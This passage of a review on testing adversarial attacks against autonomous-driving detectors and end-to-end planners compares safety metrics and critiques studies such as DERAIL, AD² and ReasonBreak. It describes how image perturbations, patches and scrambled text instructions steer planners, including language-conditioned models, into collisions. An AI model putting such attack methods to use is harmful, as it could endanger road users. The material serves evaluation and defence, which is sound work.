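| Objects beyond 20 m, 0.6 m nearer | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| Objects beyond 20 m, 0.6 m farther away | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |
| Rotated by 7.5° | 100.0 | 91.1 | 0.854 |
| Rotated by 15° | 100.0 | 78.5 | 0.798 |
| Rotated by 30° | 100.0 | 60.2 | 0.718 |
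| Rotated by 45° | 100.0 | 49.7 | 0.654 |

P-mAP and the driving score fall together among the rotated boxes, but P-mAP is poor at comparing different kinds of error. Moving distant objects farther away lowered it to 25.0 with almost no effect on driving, whereas a 45-degree rotation left it at 49.7 and harmed driving far more. The correlation with the driving score, calculated from all nine rows of the table, is only 0.21 for P-mAP and −0.64 for mAP, which means that driving tended to be worse where mAP was higher. P-mAP's weakness matters because an attack can cause several kinds of error at once.

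Even perfectly accurate boxes can be out of date before the planner receives them if the detector is slow. The researchers' latency-aware version of mAP, L-mAP, accounts for this by comparing the boxes with where the objects are when the detector finishes its calculation. BEVFormer took 416 milliseconds per frame on their hardware, during which a car at 10 metres per second travels about 4 metres. It scored 41.7 on mAP but only 18.3 on L-mAP. PointPillars took 34 milliseconds, and its L-mAP of 38.0 was close to its mAP of 39.0.

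### Three errors compared

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and its detector makes one of three errors. It reports a stationary ghost 20 metres ahead and 6 metres to the side, off the road; it reports the same ghost 20 metres ahead in the vehicle's lane; or it misses a real stationary car 20 metres ahead in the lane. Each error lasts one nuScenes frame, which represents half a second.

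| Measure | Roadside ghost | Ghost in the lane | Missed car in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKL | Near 0 | High | High |
| NDS-USC | Slightly lower | Lowered by the same amount | Slightly lower |
| FSR or MDR | FSR 1.5 m/s or 0, depending on the check | FSR 1.5 m/s | MDR 2.9 m/s² |
| EPSM object score | No change | No change | Lower, depending on severity |

Avoiding the missed car requires braking at 10² / (2 × (20 − 3)), or 2.9 m/s². This is below the critical level, but if the detector keeps missing the car, the required braking rises quickly, to 4.2 m/s² at 15 metres and 7.1 m/s² at 10 metres.

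The ghost in the lane requires the same braking, which over half a second gives an FSR of 1.5 metres per second. If the ghost lasts for two frames while the recorded vehicle drives on, FSR rises to 3.6 metres per second, which is already critical, and after three frames it reaches 7.1 metres per second.

The roadside ghost's FSR depends on how the software checks for a possible collision. The standard check of Kaul and colleagues assumes both objects can accelerate sideways. With their settings, they could collide within two seconds, so the roadside ghost also scores 1.5. Under the stricter check, which follows one predicted path for each object, the ghost scores 0.

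NDS-USC doesn't distinguish between the two ghosts, because neither matches a real object and both affect only the mAP part of the score. It also gives the missed car no more weight than a missed car anywhere else. It is better suited to boxes that have drifted, which is one effect of a perturbation attack. EPSM covers the missed car but not the ghosts. P-mAP and the RSS-based measure each count the two ghosts equally. Researchers therefore need PKL or FSR with the stricter check to judge a patch that creates ghosts. PKL alone doesn't show whether the result would be a needless stop or a crash.

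### Has anyone tested these measures under attack?

The evidence for all these measures comes from ordinary detectors or from errors that researchers added to the boxes, so the measures could fail under attack for the same reason as AP.

*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* comes closest to testing this. It searched for lists of objects that score well but make a planner crash. It used both NDS and NDS-t, a version that gives half the weight to the longest unbroken run of missed detections of an object. A tracker can bridge short gaps in detection, so NDS-t should follow safety more closely than NDS.

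The search could still find dangerous errors that scored high. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, a list of detections with 389 successes and one miss led to a collision. Its boxes were off by an average of 6 centimetres, and it scored 0.98 on NDS and 0.99 on NDS-t. The search replaced most of the original misses with small errors in position and heading, timed for the moments when the other car was close. FSR and MDR would probably have registered little, because Kaul and colleagues count a box within 2 metres of a real object as correct.

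The researchers had first adjusted the driving software so that it didn't crash in 100 random samples of typical errors in each scenario. When they made small random changes to the dangerous lists, many of the crashes disappeared while the scores stayed high. An ordinary detector might therefore produce such errors very rarely, but an attacker would be looking for them.

### Why closed-loop tests are still necessary

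Counting collisions in closed-loop runs measures the harm directly, while a measure computed from recordings can only estimate it. But collisions are rare, so comparing two attacks may take thousands of runs. Software can compute FSR or NDS-USC from the same recorded frames in minutes.

Collision counts also leave out near misses. If the vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second detects the stationary car only at 10 metres, it needs to brake at 7.1 m/s². A vehicle that can brake at 8 m/s² stops in time and one limited to 6 m/s² hits the car, so the collision count is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, although the detector made the same mistake. MDR is 7.1 m/s² in both cases and shows how little margin the late detection left.

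Driving scores change more often than collision counts, so they need fewer runs, but a vehicle that stops for every falsely detected object can lose points without becoming more likely to crash. Both measures depend on the planner, the tracker and the simulator, just as PKL depends on its network. For camera attacks, simulated images must also affect the detector as real ones would. Philion and colleagues warned in 2020 that simulators gave only biased estimates of a vehicle's performance on the road, and that road tests were hard to repeat under the same conditions.

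Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding errors worth examining, not as a substitute for closed-loop testing, and that seems the right use for all of these measures. A tester could compute FSR, MDR and signed distance errors on a large set of attacked recordings, select the scenes with the worst values, and run similar scenes in a closed loop. Including a random sample of the other scenes would show whether this selection had missed any dangerous ones.

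### What a test report should contain

No single number is enough to judge an attack on a 3D detector. A useful report would include:

- **The attack.** What the attacker knows and can change, the success rate at each distance, and the results for a harmless patch or random noise of the same size.
- **Detection scores.** AP or NDS with and without the attack, together with the confidence cut-off that the vehicle uses.
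- **The errors.** The number of ghosts and missed objects inside and outside the vehicle's path, how many frames each one lasted, and how far boxes moved nearer or farther away.
- **The effort.** FSR for ghosts and MDR for missed objects, with the reaction time and the type of collision check.
- **Closed-loop results.** Collisions with real objects, failed plans and needless hard braking as separate figures, since the safe driving rate merges the first two and leaves out the third. Each figure needs the number of runs and a confidence interval.
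- **Controls.** The same scenarios with the true objects and with no objects at all, to show how much the detector could matter.
- **The vehicle.** Its speed, braking limit, tracker settings and planner, preferably with results for a second planner.

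## What changes when one network both detects and plans?

An end-to-end model uses one network to turn camera images into a path, so an attack can change the path without a matching change in the detection boxes, and detection precision may not reflect the change. In a vehicle with separate programs, an attack on the detector can change the path only by changing the list of detected objects. In tests of end-to-end models from 2026, attacks aimed at the path did far more harm than equally large attacks with a more general aim. Better detection can still make these models safer.

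### Where detection fits in

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts of UniAD, which track objects, map the road, predict movements, estimate which areas will be occupied and plan a path. Training adds the errors of all the parts into one loss and adjusts the whole network to lower it. SparseDrive, a newer network, also outputs boxes, but it predicts other vehicles' movements and plans its own path in parallel. Transfuser condenses camera and LiDAR data into 512 numbers and computes the path from those, without a list of objects in between.

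In some end-to-end models, average precision (AP) therefore measures only one of several outputs, and in others planning doesn't use boxes. In the attacks on UniAD described earlier, for example, perturbing the network's internal signals as well as the images nearly doubled the collision rate but left recall unchanged.

### An attack aimed at unsafe paths

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, present an attack called DERAIL and test it on DiffusionDrive and three versions of another planner, GTRS. All four planners work in much the same way:

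1. The network turns the camera images into a bird's-eye-view grid of features.
2. It takes a fixed set of candidate paths, 20 for DiffusionDrive and between 4,096 and 16,384 for GTRS.
3. It uses the features to give each candidate a score.
4. It outputs the candidate with the highest score, with no separate check for collisions.

An attacker can change which path the network chooses without hiding a car or creating a ghost object. If a safe path scores 0.52 and a path into the next car scores 0.50, shifting the difference by slightly more than 0.02 makes the network choose the collision. Two of the GTRS versions also predict whether each candidate path would cause a collision, but those predictions use the same attacked features.

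DERAIL changes the front camera's image so that the planned path is too fast, drifts sideways or brakes abruptly. Bouzidi and colleagues compared it with three other perturbation attacks, all limited to changing each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 255. Ordinary projected gradient descent raises the planner's training loss, which for some planners includes detection errors as well as path errors. The encoder attack changes the image features as much as possible. DP-Attacker, originally an attack on robot controllers, raises the loss the planner computes during training. The table shows the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision that was the ego vehicle's fault.

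| Planner | No attack | Projected gradient descent | Encoder attack | DP-Attacker | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 21.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 29.8% | 16.0% | 17.9% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 30.7% | 11.2% | 30.8% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 8.0% | 5.7% | 7.5% | 25.8% |

Bouzidi and colleagues emphasise the comparison between DERAIL and DP-Attacker and write that the two attacks differ only in their aim. However, according to their appendix, DP-Attacker also starts from random noise and runs the network in training mode, unlike DERAIL. Ordinary projected gradient descent has the same starting point and mode as DERAIL, so it is a cleaner comparison, and the gap for DiffusionDrive is even wider (9.1% against 38.4%).

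The attacks also differed in how closely their pixel changes followed the direction that would make a collision more likely. On a scale where 1 means exactly that direction and 0 means an unrelated one, DERAIL averaged 0.35 and 0.50 on two recordings, while DP-Attacker averaged −0.02 and −0.07. Similarly, the attacks in the STOP-sign tests caused violations only after researchers recomputed the attacks for the distances at which the vehicle had to brake.

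The attack success rate is of little use here because Bouzidi and colleagues count any drop in a scene's driving score as a success. By this measure, the encoder attack succeeded against DiffusionDrive in 44% of scenes, although the average score rose slightly and collisions barely changed. Their conclusion also gives collision rates of up to 60.4%, but the highest collision rate in the comparison above was 50.7%, and 60.4% was the rate at which GTRS-DP left the road.

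### The patch version

Bouzidi and colleagues also made a patch version of DERAIL and pasted it digitally onto the nearest suitable vehicle, 5 to 10 metres away. The patch was half as wide and half as tall as the vehicle's outline in the image. It raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%. The share of scenes with an unsafe time-to-collision, where the ego vehicle came within too few seconds of hitting something, rose from 4.9% to 22.8%.

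A patch of random texture raised the two rates only to 2.2% and 7.1%, so most of the harm came from the computed pattern. The effect on GTRS was smaller, with its collision rate rising by 1.3 to 6.5 percentage points depending on the version.

These results probably overstate the effect of a printed patch. According to the appendix, the software computed one patch for each recording and tested it on scenes from that recording. An attacker would have to print the patch before knowing exactly what the passing vehicle's cameras would record.

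### What the NAVSIM test can show

Both sets of results come from NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses real recordings. The planner receives the recorded images and outputs one path. NAVSIM simulates a vehicle following that path and compares its position with the road edges and the recorded positions of other road users. The score for the scene drops to zero if the vehicle has an at-fault collision or leaves the road.

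The collisions are therefore with real objects, which is uncertain in the 2021 experiment by Zhang, Lou and colleagues. But, as in that experiment, the planner gets no new images after the simulated vehicle starts to move, so it can't correct an error. Other road users also don't react to the vehicle. The perturbation attack took one to two seconds to compute for each image on the researchers' hardware, which is too slow to attack every frame on the road.

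The results show that a small change to one image can make these planners choose a path into a real object, but not how often a vehicle under attack would crash. An emergency brake with its own sensor might prevent some collisions, while a vehicle that had already followed a bad path for a moment might be harder to bring back to safety.

### Driving under attack in a closed loop

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested Transfuser and Interfuser in a closed loop on one 1,130-metre route in the CARLA simulator. Interfuser also predicts where nearby objects are and has a separate safety controller that can restrict the vehicle's actions. The researchers attacked only the cameras, not LiDAR or the other sensors, and had no access to either network.

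Sahu and colleagues tested three attacks on camera images. The first blurred the images, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. The second added small perturbations meant to make object detectors report many objects that aren't there. The third simulated electromagnetic interference, which puts coloured strips across the image. The researchers attacked every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame (about twice a second).

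Without an attack, Transfuser had a Driving Score of 100 and Interfuser 74.2. The table shows their scores under attack, where lower is worse.

| Attack | Transfuser: every frame | every 4th | every 11th | Interfuser: every frame | every 4th | every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghosts, up to 4 units | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
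| Ghosts, up to 8 units | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interference, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 100.0 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
| Interference, high | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

The ghost attack lowered Transfuser's score at every setting, even though Transfuser doesn't plan from a list of objects. So a perturbation meant for detectors can also harm a network that plans without such a list. But the study didn't test random noise of the same size as a control, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the computed pattern.

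Very different driving can also produce scores close to zero. When blur affected every frame, Transfuser collided 11 times and ran three red lights. When strong interference affected every frame, it travelled about 3 metres and got stuck, with no recorded violations.

Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, but the two networks also differ in other ways. Interfuser's score rose to 100 under three of the interference settings because it had driven so cautiously in the run without an attack that it ran out of time.

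The published violation counts appear to come from a single run per setting. One collision with another vehicle lowers a score of 100 to 60, so most differences between neighbouring table cells could be due to chance. The drop in score under constant blur is more convincing because both networks scored below 2.

### Replayed dangers and closed-loop crashes

Open-loop results can also be misleading when the danger comes from another vehicle instead of altered images. *Challenger* (2025) introduced an open-loop test that uses generated videos in which another vehicle cuts in or comes dangerously close. The test checks the planned path for collisions, but the path can't change the video. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues retrained the planning parts of SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive on four kinds of additional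 scenes. They then measured collisions in both the *Challenger* test and NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test with photorealistic images.

| Additional training scenes | SparseDrive, replay | SparseDrive, closed loop | DiffusionDrive, replay | DiffusionDrive, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | 28.0% | 1.67% | 37.5% |
| Recovering from a wrong position | 0.94% | 23.8% | 0.86% | 34.7% |
| Scripted dangers | 0.91% | 17.9% | 0.78% | 34.3% |
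| Scenes in the style of *Challenger* | 0.87% | 19.1% | 0.63% | 38.8% |
| Dangers designed for that planner | 0.86% | 12.2% | 1.02% | 19.2% |

Seyam and colleagues conclude that open-loop replay results don't track closed-loop safety for these planners. The evidence is clear for DiffusionDrive, which had its lowest collision rate in replay but its highest in closed loop after training on *Challenger*-style scenes. The correlation between its replay and closed-loop collision rates, calculated from the table, is about zero.

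For SparseDrive the same correlation is 0.92, although it is calculated from five rows that differ very little in the replay test. The other replay measure, distance from the recorded path, was however a poor guide to SparseDrive's closed-loop collisions, since the version with the fewest collisions strayed farthest from the path. *DriveE2E* (2025) found similarly mixed results. The network with the smallest path error in open-loop testing did not drive best in closed loop, but the one with the largest error drove worst.

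Seyam and colleagues also checked whether the planners had detected the vehicles they hit. For both planners, in about 96% of closed-loop collisions, the network had detected the other vehicle at least half the time that vehicle was 5 to 35 metres away. Detecting an object is therefore not enough to make these planners avoid it. The check didn't measure whether the boxes were accurate, and it used images that nobody had attacked, so it doesn't establish how many crashes a camera attack would cause by making the network miss objects.

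The type of harm varies as well. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) attacked the text instructions given to NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, not the images. These models output a written explanation along with a path. The attacks changed capitalization, scrambled words and added spelling errors, and were tested on 50 closed-loop clips. With the first model, successful attacks caused about three or four additional collisions. The newer model often left the road even with clean text, and some attacks made it do so less often. A single count of incidents could therefore miss an increase in one type if another type decreased.

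### Training the detector to protect the near side

The strongest evidence that detection still matters comes from an experiment without an attack. Liao and colleagues, who also designed NDS-USC, changed how SparseDrive learns to place its boxes. They used ego-centric intersection over union (EC-IoU), which gives more weight to the parts of an object closest to the ego vehicle. For a point at distance r from the ego vehicle, on an object whose centre is at distance r₀, the weight is

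w = (r₀ / r)^α

A larger α puts more emphasis on the near side. If P is the predicted box and G the true box, both seen from above, then

EC-IoU = W(P ∩ G) / [ W(G) + A(P) − A(P ∩ G) ]

A is ordinary area, W is area multiplied by the weights, and P ∩ G is the part the two boxes share. A perfect box scores 1.

Suppose a car 4 metres long has its centre 10 metres straight ahead, and the detector places a box of the right size 1 metre too near or 1 metre too far. Ordinary IoU is 0.60 in both cases. With α = 2, and ignoring the car's width, EC-IoU is 0.66 for the nearer box and 0.54 for the farther one. With α = 4, the values are 0.72 and 0.47. Training with this loss therefore penalises the detector more for placing the box too far away, which is the more dangerous error.

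Liao and colleagues added the loss to SparseDrive's usual detection loss and left the rest of the training unchanged. They trained each version ten times and averaged the results on nuScenes recordings.

| SparseDrive version | NDS | Tracking score (AMOTA) | Collision rate | Distance from recorded path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 52.4% | 37.0% | 0.111% | 0.59 m |
| With EC-IoU, α = 2 | 51.7% | 36.5% | 0.086% | 0.60 m |
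| With EC-IoU, α = 4 | 51.5% | 36.2% | 0.078% | 0.60 m |

The collision rate fell by 29.7% with α = 4, although the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) and the tracking score both got slightly worse. The boxes' average EC-IoU, a detection measure that emphasises the near side, improved along with safety, from 42.5% to 43.3%. This is compatible with the 96% figure from Seyam and colleagues, because a planner can detect a car and still hit it if the box is in the wrong place.

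The absolute improvement is only 0.033 percentage points, or about one collision in 3,000. Liao and colleagues give no margins of error, but when Seyam and colleagues retrained SparseDrive, its collision rate on nuScenes had a standard deviation of 0.006 to 0.029 points between runs. If the spread was similar here, averaging ten runs makes it unlikely that random variation in training explains the whole improvement.

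It is less certain that the extra weight on the near side was responsible. SparseDrive's usual loss doesn't measure overlap, and Liao and colleagues don't compare EC-IoU with a version trained on ordinary IoU, so some of the benefit might come from adding any overlap loss. The collision rate was lower with α = 4 than with α = 2, which is modest evidence that the weighting helped.

The test is also open-loop. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites earlier research in which removing the perception input hardly changed path errors or collision rates on nuScenes. The vehicle's own speed and motion were enough to produce most of the result. Only the detection loss changed in the SparseDrive experiment, so detection training did affect the planned paths. However, a 30% reduction on these recordings may not mean 30% fewer crashes on the road.

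### Is the gap wider?

When separate programs detect and plan, weighting detection errors by their position, direction and duration can make a detection score a better guide to safety. An end-to-end model might choose an unsafe path even with a perfect detection score, because the path can depend on features that never become bounding boxes. Safety tests therefore need to examine the chosen path directly.

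Nobody has yet shown whether the gap between detection precision and safety is wider when one network both detects and plans. Neither Bouzidi and colleagues nor Sahu and colleagues report detection scores under their attacks, which may have lowered average precision (AP) a lot or hardly at all. SparseDrive would suit a test because it outputs both boxes and a path. Researchers could attack its detection and its path separately, with the same limit on pixel changes, and record AP and closed-loop collisions each time. The gap would be wider if the path attack caused many more collisions than the detection attack for the same loss of AP, and if this difference was larger than in a vehicle with separate programs for detection and planning.
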